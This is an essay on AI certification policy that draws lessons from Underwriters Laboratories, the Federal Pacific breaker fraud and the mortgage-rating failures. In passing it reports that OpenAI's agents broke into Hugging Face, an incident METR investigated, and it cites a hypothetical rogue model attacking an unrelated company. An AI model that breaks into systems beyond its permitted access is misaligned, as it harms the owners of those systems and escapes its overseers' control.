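# Product-Safety Certifiers and Credit-Rating Agencies as Models for Certifying AI

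## What a certifier does and what can bend its judgment

In AI certification, an outside body judges an AI model, or the company that built it, and tells others the result. Most AI certification is still only proposed, and American politicians and companies are now deciding who the outside body should be. In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House AI task force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry runs or funds to make and enforce rules for its own members (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). In September, California's governor signed a law with criteria for designating independent verification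 organizations (IVOs), private certifiers that a government licenses or designates (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). Congress has three serious bills on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Two rely on IVOs, and the third would put government evaluators inside the companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability insurers to do the job (2026, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

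People on every side of this choice argue from the example of older certifiers, especially Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and the credit-rating agencies. UL has tested electrical goods since 1894, and its mark is a familiar sign of safety. The rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. "Certifier" here means any outside body that judges a product or firm and tells others the result.

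### Why anyone needs a certifier

Sellers usually know more than buyers about what they sell. In finance, borrowers tend to know better than their lenders whether they can and will repay, as *How to Reform the Credit-Rating Process* (Herring and Kane, 2016) notes.

Suppose a safe kettle costs $30 to make and is worth $40 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs $10 and is worth $16. Half the kettles on sale are safe. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $28, the average value of the two. At that price the makers of safe kettles lose money and stop making them, so only unsafe kettles remain. The economist George Akerlof made this argument famous in 1970 with used cars.

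With a certifier whom buyers believe, safe kettles can sell for up to $40, and their maker would pay as much as $10 a kettle for the mark. Client-pays, the arrangement in which the party being judged pays for the judgment (usually called issuer-pays in credit ratings), thus has an innocent origin. But the maker of unsafe kettles, who earns $6 a kettle without the mark, could earn $30 with it. A false mark is therefore worth up to $24 a kettle to that maker, more than twice what an honest mark is worth to the maker of safe kettles. The temptation lasts as long as buyers believe the mark.

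Experience does not always correct such errors in time. A buyer soon notices that a kettle heats slowly, but may not discover its bad insulation until it causes a fire. A bond can pay on schedule for years before it defaults.

Another reason for the public to want certifiers is third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither made, bought nor used a product. Weil gives the example of a rogue AI model that attacks a company with no connection to its developer or user. The victim had no chance to look for a certification mark, so a certificate protects such people only if somebody with power over the developer, such as a regulator or an insurer, acts on it.

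### Certificates, ratings, audits and accreditation

The Center for Democracy & Technology complained in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, divide the work more carefully. Testing establishes some characteristic of a product. Attestation is a separate step that declares, based on the evidence, that the product meets a requirement, so a laboratory can test a model thoroughly without certifying it. Surveillance later checks whether the declaration still holds.

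A pass/fail certificate, such as UL's mark, is an independent body's statement that a product has met criteria fixed in advance. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, gives a similar definition. Buyers can't tell from the certificate how well a product did, because a kettle that barely passed carries the same mark as one that passed easily. The certificate also gives assurance only about what the criteria cover. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about its heating element.

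A graded rating places its subject on a scale, usually with no pass mark. Credit-rating agencies judge the risk that a borrower will miss payments on a bond and express it in letters, with AAA the safest (Congressional Research Service, *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*, 2010). A single rating is hard to prove wrong because it is a forecast, and one AAA bond's default may just be bad luck. The record of many bonds with the same grade, often over years, is needed to show whether the agency graded well.

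An audit against a firm's own rules can establish that the firm did what it promised, but not that its promises were adequate, and a firm that promised little will find the audit easy. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, suits this kind of audit. Under it, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify the claims, an approach that GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out. Under the White House timetable, auditors may have little to audit against for the first month, because the six companies are to hire them by 31 December but, by Stan's account, the companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

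Accreditation is a judgment about the certifier: a higher body formally finds it competent and independent. The best-developed American example for product safety belongs to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, which recognizes private laboratories to certify electrical and other equipment. OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999) describe the procedure. Assessors visit the applicant, typically for two or three days. The agency publishes a preliminary finding, takes public comments and then decides, and recognition lasts five years before the laboratory must apply again. A laboratory has to show the following:

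- It has the equipment, staff and procedures to test against the relevant standards.
- It controls the use of its mark and inspects actual production after the first approval.
- It is completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors of the products, and of the employers who use them.
- It has working procedures for reporting its findings and handling complaints.

The laboratories sell their services to manufacturers, so OSHA does not treat an ordinary testing fee as a breach of "complete independence". People who demand independent AI auditors sometimes mean something broader by "independent".

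Any of these judgments can be voluntary or compulsory. NTIA thought a rigorous voluntary certificate could push AI companies to compete on trustworthiness. Compulsory certification before release amounts to a license. The agency recorded strong support for licensing the riskiest models, but also a worry that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers. Compulsion also changes the client's motive, because a firm that needs a certificate to sell will want one even if no customer cares about it.

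### Six questions to ask of any scheme

Labels such as "independent" or "third-party" leave out most of what matters about a certifier. Six questions recover it.

- Who writes the standard? It may be the certifier, the industry, a government or the firm under judgment. The form matters as well as the author. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a performance standard for a water pipe fixes the pressure it must withstand, while a design standard tells the maker to use copper of a certain gauge and so rules out a better material.
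- Who tests? A certifier may run its own tests or rely on data from the client. OSHA permits its laboratories some of the latter, under conditions.
- Who chooses the tester? Where the client chooses, shopping becomes possible: the client approaches several certifiers and uses the most favorable one.
- Who pays? The payer and the chooser are often the same party but need not be. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.
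- Who loses if the tester is wrong? The loss may be money, reputation or a license. For a tail risk, a very unlikely loss too large for the responsible firm or its insurer to pay, the answer may be nobody who had a say in the test.
- Who is harmed? Buyers who can be hurt have a reason to insist on strict testing. Bystanders have the same reason and no purchase to withhold.

The table shows the answers to these questions for UL at two dates, for a rating agency just before the mortgage crisis, and for a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokers.

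| | UL in 1900 | UL today | A rating agency in 2006 | A body like FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Fire insurers and the laboratory | Standards organizations, including UL's own | The agency | The body itself, with its government regulator's approval |
| Who tests? | The laboratory | The laboratory, with follow-up inspections of production | The agency's analysts, largely on the issuer's data | The body's own examiners |
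| Who chooses the tester? | Mainly the insurers | The manufacturer, among recognized laboratories | The issuer of the security | Nobody; firms must belong |
| Who pays? | Fire insurers, at first | The manufacturer | The issuer | Member firms, through fees |
| Who loses if the tester is wrong? | The insurers, in fire claims | The laboratory, in reputation and perhaps its recognition | The agency, in reputation but seldom in court | The body, in its standing with the regulator |
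| Who is harmed? | Owners and occupants of buildings, and neighbors | Mostly buyers and their households | Investors, then the wider economy | Brokers' customers |

### Why the usual contrast is too simple

A manufacturer today chooses its laboratory and pays the bill, just as the issuer of a mortgage security chose and paid its rating agency in 2006. Intertek, a competitor of UL, advertised this choice in *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), when OSHA recognized 19 laboratories. The two middle columns of the table therefore do not fit the familiar account, in which the market kept UL, a private certifier, honest and the rating agencies failed because their clients paid them. If choosing and paying were enough to ruin a certifier, the marks on electrical goods should have lost their meaning by now.

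Competition does not distinguish the two cases in the expected way either. UL was nearly alone in its field for much of its history. OSHA recounts that, until a rule change in 1988, its regulations required or implied certification by just two organizations, UL and Factory Mutual, and that other laboratories complained this cost them business. The rating agencies had rivals and valuable reputations to protect. Herring and Kane quote the president of Standard & Poor's as saying in May 2010 that agencies should compete on the quality of their analysis and the strength of their staff.

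How much the rating agencies competed is debatable. In *Ratings Reform* (2011), the legal scholar John Coffee described a "shared oligopoly". He blamed it, along with issuer-pays and the agencies' near immunity from lawsuits, for their weak incentive to get ratings right. Congress had already passed a law in 2006 that was meant to increase competition and that put registered agencies under the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *Action Needed to Improve Rating Agency Registration Program and Performance-Related Disclosures* (2010), by GAO, the congressional audit office. The same episode can therefore serve as a warning against too much competition or too little. UL, which some people cite in favor of competing AI certifiers, made its name with few competitors.

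Weil looks to other rows of the table. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire underwriters, who paid when it was wrong, and that manufacturers' fees do little damage today because the buyers of electrical goods are usually the people a bad product would hurt, so they demand safe ones. The first point fits the table well. The second is a weaker explanation, because the investors who bought mortgage securities also lost money on them, and their demand for safety did not keep the ratings sound. There must be another difference between the two cases, perhaps how soon a buyer can detect a mistake, or whether the buyer wants a safe product or merely one that satisfies a rule.

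### The 2010 proposal to copy Underwriters Laboratories

This comparison has already been made in finance. In May 2010 the US Senate added two amendments on rating agencies to its financial reform bill. Senator Al Franken's would have had a neutral arbiter, instead of the issuer, choose the agency for each new security. Senator George LeMieux's removed legal requirements to obtain a rating. *Financial Safety and Fire Safety*, a post by the pseudonymous engineer27 on the economics blog The Baseline Scenario, argued that UL was already a working model for reform. UL's experts also assess a risk, the market or the law demands their approval, and the seller pays, yet UL had worked for over a century.

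The post gave two reasons for UL's success. UL was entirely nonprofit until 2007, so it had little incentive to relax its standards to earn more fees. It also faced no real competition in the United States, so manufacturers had no leverage over it. Franken's arbiter would reproduce the second condition, and LeMieux's amendment might make room for a nonprofit rater.

The claim about competition was out of date. OSHA had recognized its first laboratory under the new rule in 1989, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and one of the blog's readers listed three rivals of UL. If UL was still doing good work in 2010, it was doing so in a market where manufacturers could choose another certifier.

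Most of the readers who replied to engineer27 rejected the analogy. They were anonymous and offered more argument than evidence, but several of their arguments are good. One reader argued that adding a part to an appliance costs its manufacturer money, while adding a layer to a security costs almost nothing and can profitably hide a defect. Another argued that the laws of physics don't change, so engineers can usually trace a fire to its cause and would soon notice if UL had failed, while even the leading experts in finance disagree about what is safe. A third said that using a substandard component saves only a cent or two, while selling weak collateral under a AAA grade brings a large gain. There was also the practical objection that a new nonprofit agency would have to win investors away from three incumbents with 97% of the market.

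Other readers doubted that UL deserved its reputation. One had spent four years getting UL to authorize a new class of fire suppressant that other bodies had already approved, and judged UL fine with familiar products but "horrible tackling innovation". Another thought shoppers hardly ever look for the mark, and credited safety to building codes and to the inspectors and trade unions with a stake in keeping those codes strict. If that is right, buyers' demand contributed less to safety than engineer27 or Weil supposes.

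On the points the readers raised, a frontier AI model resembles a mortgage security more than a toaster. It is complex, new, and hard to measure. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. One reader in 2010 also proposed that the rater and the insurer should be the same entity, an idea close to Weil's.

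In the Dodd-Frank Act, the reform law that came out of the debate, Congress ordered a study of Franken's proposal, as Schmid notes in *Rebuilding the Fallen House of Cards*, but it did not copy UL's model.

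## How Underwriters Laboratories earned trust and then acquired competitors

### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

UL began as a service to fire insurers, but for most of the twentieth century manufacturers' fees funded it and it had almost no competitors. It has faced recognized competitors since 1989 and has had outside shareholders since 2024. Its reputation has survived each of these changes, so it is hard to attribute that reputation to any one of these arrangements alone.

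UL's founder, William Henry Merrill, was a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. Wernick's encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* says that fires kept breaking out there, while UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair passed without a major electrical fire. Either way, insurers were covering buildings full of untested equipment. Two regional groups of fire underwriters gave Merrill modest support, and he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment.

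Merrill's first test, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper that its maker said would neither absorb water nor burn. The paper did absorb water, which ruled it out as insulation, but Merrill couldn't make it burn. The insurers had good reason to want accurate results, because a falsely favorable one would cost them money when a building caught fire. The laboratory ran about 1,000 tests in its first five years and published its first list of approved fittings in 1898.

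Manufacturers began paying while the insurers were still in charge. UL's 1901 charter already provided for contracts with manufacturers about recommending their appliances to insurance organizations. In a 1912 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011), George Babb, president of UL's sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, said the Board had paid for the buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends. Each manufacturer, he said, paid UL's best estimate of the operating cost of testing its own goods. Around 1916 the fees became enough to run the whole laboratory, and the insurers ended their direct support.

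The electric iron is some evidence that UL stayed strict after the insurers stopped funding it. Irons went on sale in 1912 and sold well, but early models often started fires when left on. According to Wernick, UL did not list any flat irons until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed its tests. UL therefore went without listing fees from a popular product for about ten years after the insurers' funding ended.

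Some manufacturers resisted. Babb reported that UL had needed five years of discussion to reach terms with the makers of rubber-covered wire. Some fire-hose makers had still not agreed to terms, and one had sued the Board in December 1911, alleging that it was a monopoly in restraint of trade. The lawsuit suggests that the company found it hard to do without the label.

### Who asks for the mark

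The legal power to approve a product belongs to a government body, often the local building or electrical inspector, rather than to UL. Inspectors rely on laboratories because nobody can test every switch in a new house. The National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, refers to "listed" and "labeled" equipment and leaves it to the laboratories to publish the lists, as the City of Boise's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* explains. Other rules name UL directly. The federal court in *Badalamenti v Resideo Technologies* noted that "the law routinely relies on UL", citing a federal regulation on certain lighting fixtures and a New Jersey regulation on school-bus parts.

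Insurers kept asking for UL's certificates after they stopped funding the laboratory. In the early 1920s, UL issued airworthiness certificates for 35 aircraft, whose owners could not get insurance without them. Large retailers also often insist on a recognized certification mark, partly to limit their own liability.

How much shoppers care about the UL mark is harder to establish. According to SDM, a security-industry magazine, the plaintiff in *Badalamenti* said he would not have bought his alarm, whose packaging called it "UL listed", had he known that it fell short of UL's standards. But a plaintiff in such a case has to say something like that. Sellers, at least, think the mark is worth faking. In June 2026, a Chinese company that sells electric scooters and e-bikes through Amazon accepted a permanent injunction against falsely using UL's logo (Weld, 2026, *Chinese E-Bike Seller Agrees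 To Stop Using UL Seal*).

### How a circuit breaker gets the mark

A household circuit breaker is a simple example of the procedure. It should carry its rated current indefinitely and cut the power when the current goes too high.

The process starts with a written standard, which for breakers is UL 489. A 20-amp breaker must carry 20 amps, and must trip within a specified time at 27 amps (135% of its rating) and at 40 amps (200%). A two-pole breaker, the kind that feeds a clothes dryer, must also trip when only one pole is overloaded. The standard also includes an endurance test, in which the tester switches the handle on and off many times.

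The manufacturer submits samples and pays for the tests, which often cost several thousand dollars per product and usually take about six months. If the samples pass, UL lists the product and authorizes the manufacturer to put UL's label on each breaker it makes. The manufacturer then applies the label in its own factory, and by doing so declares that each breaker meets the standard.

After approving a product, UL therefore sends inspectors to the factory without notice. They compare current production with the approved design and watch or carry out further tests. The manufacturer pays for these visits too. If the product no longer complies, UL can stop the use of its labels and eventually withdraw the listing. Electrical inspectors and electricians then have no basis for accepting new stock, although breakers already installed stay in place.

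Merrill regarded the factory visits, which UL had begun in 1905 with fire extinguishers, as the most important part of the system. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 address in which he called it a fallacy, and unjust to both maker and user, to judge a large output by testing a sample. By then 60% of UL's work took place away from its laboratories. Its inspectors worked at about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and attached labels only to goods that matched the approved sample. They had used about 40 million labels in the previous year, compared with a few thousand when the service began. For some industries, UL also obtained articles that had been in use for three months to several years, retested them, and compared the makers' faults month by month.

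Merrill also thought the labels protected honest manufacturers, because price competition no longer forced them to reduce quality.

### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

UL's best-documented failure involved the same product and procedure. Federal Pacific Electric, a New Jersey company, was among the most popular American makers of circuit breakers from the 1950s to the early 1980s. Its "Stab-Lok" panels went into millions of homes with UL labels, although a large share of the breakers could not pass UL 489.

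The fullest account is *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2024) by Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who tested the breakers under contract to the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Aronstein reports that Federal Pacific's own staff ran both the listing tests and the follow-up tests at the company's premises while a UL inspector watched. UL did not test the breakers independently. The staff cheated, and UL maintained that it had not known.

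The fraud came to light because Federal Pacific was sold to Reliance Electric in 1979, shortly before Exxon bought Reliance. Reliance tested the breakers and reported the problem to the CPSC in June 1980. In a July statement, it said that most of the breakers' UL labels appeared to have come from "improper practices". According to Reliance, UL then withdrew its listing from nearly the whole line. InspectAPedia, a building-inspection website, reproduces the July statement in *Reliance Electric Co. Press Release cites Product Defects, Improper Practices*.

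Reliance had a motive for blaming the previous owners. In 1982 it sued the trust that had arranged the sale for $345 million, according to Hansen and Kardon's *Federal Pacific Electric* (2009), an article for home inspectors. But a New Jersey court also found, in a later homeowners' suit in which Reliance was itself a defendant, that Federal Pacific had cheated in its tests to obtain UL's approval. The court's notice to homeowners, published in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*, covers breakers that Federal Pacific made and sold between June 1971 and July 1980.

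Aronstein collects the results of several rounds of testing against UL's criteria:

| Tester | Breakers tested | Did not trip at 135% of rating | Jammed, or did not trip at 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC, around 1980 | 27 two-pole | 74% | 19% |
| Wright-Malta, for the CPSC | 122 two-pole | 51% | 10% |
| Aronstein and a colleague, later | 718 two-pole | 42% | 8% |
| Aronstein and a colleague, later | 1,726 single-pole | 13% | 0.3% |

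The later samples came from volunteers, some perhaps because they had already had trouble, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower. But breakers from many different homes failed at rates not far from those of the early 1980s. Wright-Malta also found that wear increased failures. With the current on one pole, failures at 135% rose from 51% to 65% after 500 operations of the handle.

The harm the breakers did is less certain. The CPSC (1983) confirmed that they failed UL's tests but closed its investigation without deciding whether they were dangerous. A full answer would have cost several million dollars, and the agency's budget for the year was $34 million. Reliance argued that the breakers would trip at most overloads unless somebody had operated them in a "repetitive, abusive manner". Hansen and Kardon reply that UL's own standard calls for repeated operation of the handle. Aronstein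 has since combined national fire statistics with the failure rates to estimate that the defect accounts for about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. Aronstein presents these figures as correct in magnitude rather than exact, and they do not come from counting fires that investigators traced to a breaker.

The public was slow to learn what the tests had found. Requests for the CPSC's records began in 1984, and Reliance objected in a 120-page memorandum. Judge Randolph's 1991 opinion in *Reliance Electric Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* sent much of the disputed material back to the agency because it had not explained why it thought the material was accurate. When the New Jersey suit ended in 2008, original owners in that state received $500 each.

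UL was a nonprofit with little competition in these years, so it had no obvious need to please Federal Pacific. It may have left the testing to the company's staff simply because that was cheaper. A certifier can evidently fail by relying on its client's tests, whether or not the client's money has made it lenient.

Factory visits also have limits. In FindLaw's *Suing Underwriters Laboratories in a Products Liability case*, a plaintiffs' lawyer who sued UL over imported Christmas lights and settled during the trial says Chinese plants outsourced production to people working at home. If that one-sided account is right, inspecting the plants would have revealed little about the lights.

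### Rivals under a common rule

The electrical rules of OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, allow employers to use many kinds of equipment only if a qualified laboratory has approved them. In 1988, OSHA opened the market by replacing the privileged position of UL and Factory Mutual with criteria that any laboratory could try to meet (29 CFR 1910.7). There are now 21 or 22 Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs), slightly more than in 2020, including the Canadian standards group CSA and two German TÜV companies. Eurofins' *NRTL Standards* claims that a laboratory the company now owns was the first to be recognized.

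Besides requiring competence and independence, OSHA recognizes each laboratory only for particular test standards, so a laboratory with expertise in gas heaters can't certify circuit breakers on that basis alone. Each laboratory puts its own registered mark on the products it certifies. The program formally covers only workplaces, but cities such as Boise refer builders to the same laboratories, so it also affects homes.

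OSHA keeps a list of acceptable test standards but writes none of them itself. Most are consensus standards from bodies such as the American National Standards Institute, the electrical engineers' institute IEEE and UL itself, and OSHA revises the list from time to time, most recently in February 2026. If every laboratory could write its own breaker standard, a manufacturer could choose the laboratory with the easiest one. Because all laboratories share the list, a rival of UL must also test breakers against UL 489, and can compete on price, speed or service. It could also compete by applying the standard carelessly. The list does not prevent this, so prevention depends on OSHA's assessments and the laboratory's concern for its own reputation.

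Under the arrangement, UL still wrote many of the standards its rivals had to use. Since 2000 it has moved toward having panels of manufacturers, trade associations, consumer groups and regulators vote on proposed standards. UL also kept a commercial advantage that the rule could not remove. Eurofins still tells customers that the need for a UL approval is "a common misconception".

There is no good evidence on whether certified products became safer or more dangerous after the rivals entered. OSHA's description of the program covers which laboratories may test which products, but it gives no failure rates by laboratory or year. A fair comparison would need those rates for similar products before and after 1989, adjusted for changes in building codes and imports.

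Circuit breakers again provide the closest thing to data, but they are of little help because Aronstein does not sort the results by certifier. The worst breakers for which a maker obtained UL's label by fraud predate UL's rivals. Aronstein found an even higher failure rate in a brand of replacement breaker sold more recently, but good results in new breakers from Eaton, Square D and General Electric.

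### Nonprofit owners and a listed company

UL reincorporated as a nonprofit in 1936 and won a tax ruling upholding that status in 1954. At the start of 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit subsidiary. Since 2022 UL has consisted of three organizations: UL Research Institutes, the nonprofit parent; UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit that writes standards; and UL Solutions, the company that sells testing and certification. UL Solutions listed its shares in New York in April 2024, but the nonprofits kept control. It had revenue of $2.68 billion and net income of $276 million in 2023, compared with sales of $351.5 million for all of UL in 1997.

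The split partly separates the people who write standards from the people who sell tests against them, which rival laboratories have reason to welcome. It also gives the tester outside shareholders, who gain when more manufacturers choose UL. Nonprofit status, which engineer27 partly credited for UL's success, is therefore a weaker reason to trust UL now. The nonprofits still control the company, but they too profit from its sales. It is too soon to judge how the share listing has affected the quality of testing.

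### Why people trust the mark

Weil is right that the insurers mattered, since they built the laboratory and were its main audience when it settled on written standards, published lists and factory inspection. But UL has operated without their contributions for more than a century, and manufacturers were paying its running costs before that. Insurers' money is a good explanation of how UL became strict, but a poor one of why it refused to list irons in the early 1920s.

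Weil's explanation for the later period is that the buyers are the people at risk. That may be true of irons and kettles, but electricians and builders buy circuit breakers, while the occupants of the house bear the risk. Aronstein remarks that the label gave sellers, installers and inspectors "procedural protection" whether or not the breaker worked. Electricians and builders need a breaker with a label, but they have only a weak interest in whether the label is accurate.

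Frequent, visible failures probably keep certifiers careful, but only for products that fail in that way. Some of engineer27's readers thought that UL's mistakes would soon be noticed, as they would be with an iron that sets fire to the ironing board. But a circuit breaker that can't trip looks like any other until there is an overload, and Aronstein saw only two breakers trip in 43 years in the same house. Even after a fire, investigators usually look for what started it and seldom establish whether a breaker should have stopped it. The fraud at Federal Pacific involved circuit breakers, and it went on for years.

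Shared standards made it possible to prove that fraud, though they did not prevent it either. Reliance, the CPSC and Aronstein could each put 135% of the rated current through a breaker and see whether it tripped, without relying on UL or Federal Pacific. Anyone who doubts a UL listing can repeat the test on a product from a shop. This seems to be the best-supported of the five explanations, provided that somebody actually repeats the tests.

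Legal demand for certification guaranteed UL a steady flow of clients who, before 1989, had almost nowhere else to go, so UL could fail a product without losing the customer. It also made the label very valuable to manufacturers that could not earn it honestly. Federal Pacific sold $100 million worth of the defective products in 1979 alone. Without the label it could hardly have sold any, because inspectors would have rejected the installations.

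For most of UL's history these conditions were all present together, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Two have since changed, as manufacturers gained a choice of laboratory and UL's testing business gained shareholders. The mark's reputation has survived both changes. This is only weak evidence against the view that it depended on monopoly or nonprofit status, because a reputation can outlast the quality that earned it, and nobody has measured that quality.

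## How credit-rating agencies came to misjudge mortgage securities

Researchers have checked credit ratings much more closely than UL's mark, because the agencies record every grade and every later change. In the 2000s, ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up fairly well while ratings of mortgage securities collapsed, although the same agencies rated both and the seller paid for the rating in both cases.

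### A forecast that the law came to rely on

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) explains that S&P grades securities by their probability of default and Moody's by their expected loss, which also depends on how much investors recover after a default. Grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB and lower letters, in steps called notches. BBB- is the lowest investment grade, and anything below it is junk. The same grade should indicate about the same risk on any kind of security, so an AAA mortgage security should be as safe as an AAA company's debt.

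Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription, but around 1970 the agencies began charging issuers instead, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. The law had already given some investors a reason to want high ratings for their own sake. In 1936 the regulator of national banks barred them from holding bonds below investment grade, as Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade magazine, recounts. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its rule on how much capital brokers must hold, and its staff chose to accept those from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The SEC never defined what made an agency "nationally recognized" or explained how a newcomer might qualify, an approach the Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up as "we know it when we see it". By 2000 the SEC had recognized only four more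 agencies.

Ratings eventually helped determine how much capital the law required banks, insurers and brokers to hold, and what it allowed pension funds and money market funds to buy. An investor limited to investment grade could not lend directly to a company rated B, but could buy an AAA security made from a pool of loans to such companies. The security paid more interest than a corporate bond with the same grade. Much as an electrician needs a breaker with a label, this investor needed a security with the grade, and a stricter agency that withheld it was only an obstacle. The Senate report listed these legal requirements among the pressures on agencies to inflate their ratings.

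The law can't be the whole explanation, because money market funds could also buy AA securities, yet issuers created few of them. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors thought of AAA as riskless and everything else as risky.

### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Suppose a bank buys 100 risky mortgages of equal size. Each has a 10% chance of default, and a mortgage that defaults pays nothing (in reality the lender recovers part of the money by selling the house). The bank sells claims on the pool in three slices, or tranches. The bottom slice absorbs the first 15 defaults and the middle slice the next five. The top slice, which is 80% of the pool, loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default.

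If the mortgages default independently of one another, about ten will default, and the chance of more than 20 defaulting is only 0.08%. An agency could therefore reasonably give the top slice its highest grade, even though none of the mortgages is safe. In real deals, 70% to 85% of the securities were typically rated AAA.

Now suppose that defaults depend on house prices. Nine times in ten, prices hold up and each mortgage has a 7% chance of default. One time in ten, prices fall across the country and that chance rises to 37%. Each mortgage still has a 10% chance of default overall, so an analyst who examined the loans one at a time would notice no difference. But when prices fall, about 37 mortgages default. The two lower slices lose everything and the top slice loses about a fifth of its value. The chance of a loss on the top slice is now 10%, more than a hundred times the chance in the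 first calculation.

Benmelech and Dlugosz derive the general result in an appendix on a model that Moody's used. Let *p* be the default probability that the state of the economy sets for every mortgage in the pool, and let *m* be its average. The share of *n* mortgages that default then has a variance of

*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × Var(*p*)

The first term reflects the bad luck of individual borrowers and shrinks as the pool grows. The second reflects the economy they share, so it stays the same however many mortgages are added. In the example, Var(*p*) is 0.0081, so the standard deviation of the default rate can't fall below nine percentage points. If defaults were unrelated, it would be three points for 100 mortgages and 0.3 for 10,000. The correlation between any two defaults is Var(*p*) divided by *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.09 here, small enough that an analyst could easily mistake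 it for zero.

Banks then applied the same method to the slices. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of bonds, loans or other securities that a bank divides into slices by priority. In the example, the middle slice of a mortgage pool has a 4% chance of some loss if defaults are unrelated. A bank could buy the middle slices of 100 such pools. If the pools were also unrelated, the chance that more than 20 of those slices would suffer a loss would be below one in two billion. On that reasoning, 80% of the new CDO would also deserve AAA. But a nationwide fall in house prices would wipe out practically every middle slice at the same time, and therefore the entire CDO.

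Real CDOs were close to this example. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 that held mainly other structured securities (securities made by pooling and slicing). On average, 70% of the holdings were mortgage securities and 19% were slices of other CDOs, which were themselves concentrated in housing. About three quarters of the holdings dated from 2005 and 2006, so they were also concentrated in time.

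### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The commission's chair, Angelides (2010), told a hearing that Moody's had rated 42,625 mortgage securities AAA in those years. In 2006 alone it rated 9,029 of them AAA, or more than 30 every working day. By comparison, only four American companies held a AAA rating in 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion of mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

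Benmelech and Dlugosz used Moody's database to track structured securities of every kind. Moody's downgraded 36,346 of them in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, nearly a third of them AAA. About 7% of all the securities were downgraded in each year. This is far below Angelides's 83% because the data include older securities and other kinds of loan, and end in September 2008. The downgrades were more unusual in size than in number, averaging 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, compared with 2.5 in each of the two years before. Of the securities that fell eight notches or more, 86% dated from 2006 or later.

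A downgrade is a changed forecast rather than a missed payment, so these figures don't show how much investors lost. Reported losses give some indication. By February 2009, financial institutions worldwide had written down $520 billion, including $218 billion (42%) on CDOs made from other structured securities.

### Model error and leniency

The collapse could have come from an honest mistake about house prices, a wish to please clients, or both. Benmelech and Dlugosz add that the two can reinforce each other. If issuers know that one agency's model produces ratings that are too high, they will take their business to that agency.

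There is good evidence that the agencies' models were flawed. They did not properly allow for a nationwide fall in house prices. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which analysts at Wachovia Securities called "outdated and implausible" in 2005. The agencies did know that correlation mattered. Moody's introduced a new method for mortgage-heavy CDOs in 2004 because it thought that such concentrated pools made many simultaneous defaults more likely. The finance specialist Arturo Cifuentes later found in a rough calculation, which he did not consider conclusive, that the new method's assumptions were laxer than the old ones.

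*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one major agency's data on 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, including the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA. The model was fairly standard, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built. But the model's results had a correlation of only 0.49 with the AAA shares that the agency actually granted, a mismatch that error alone does not explain.

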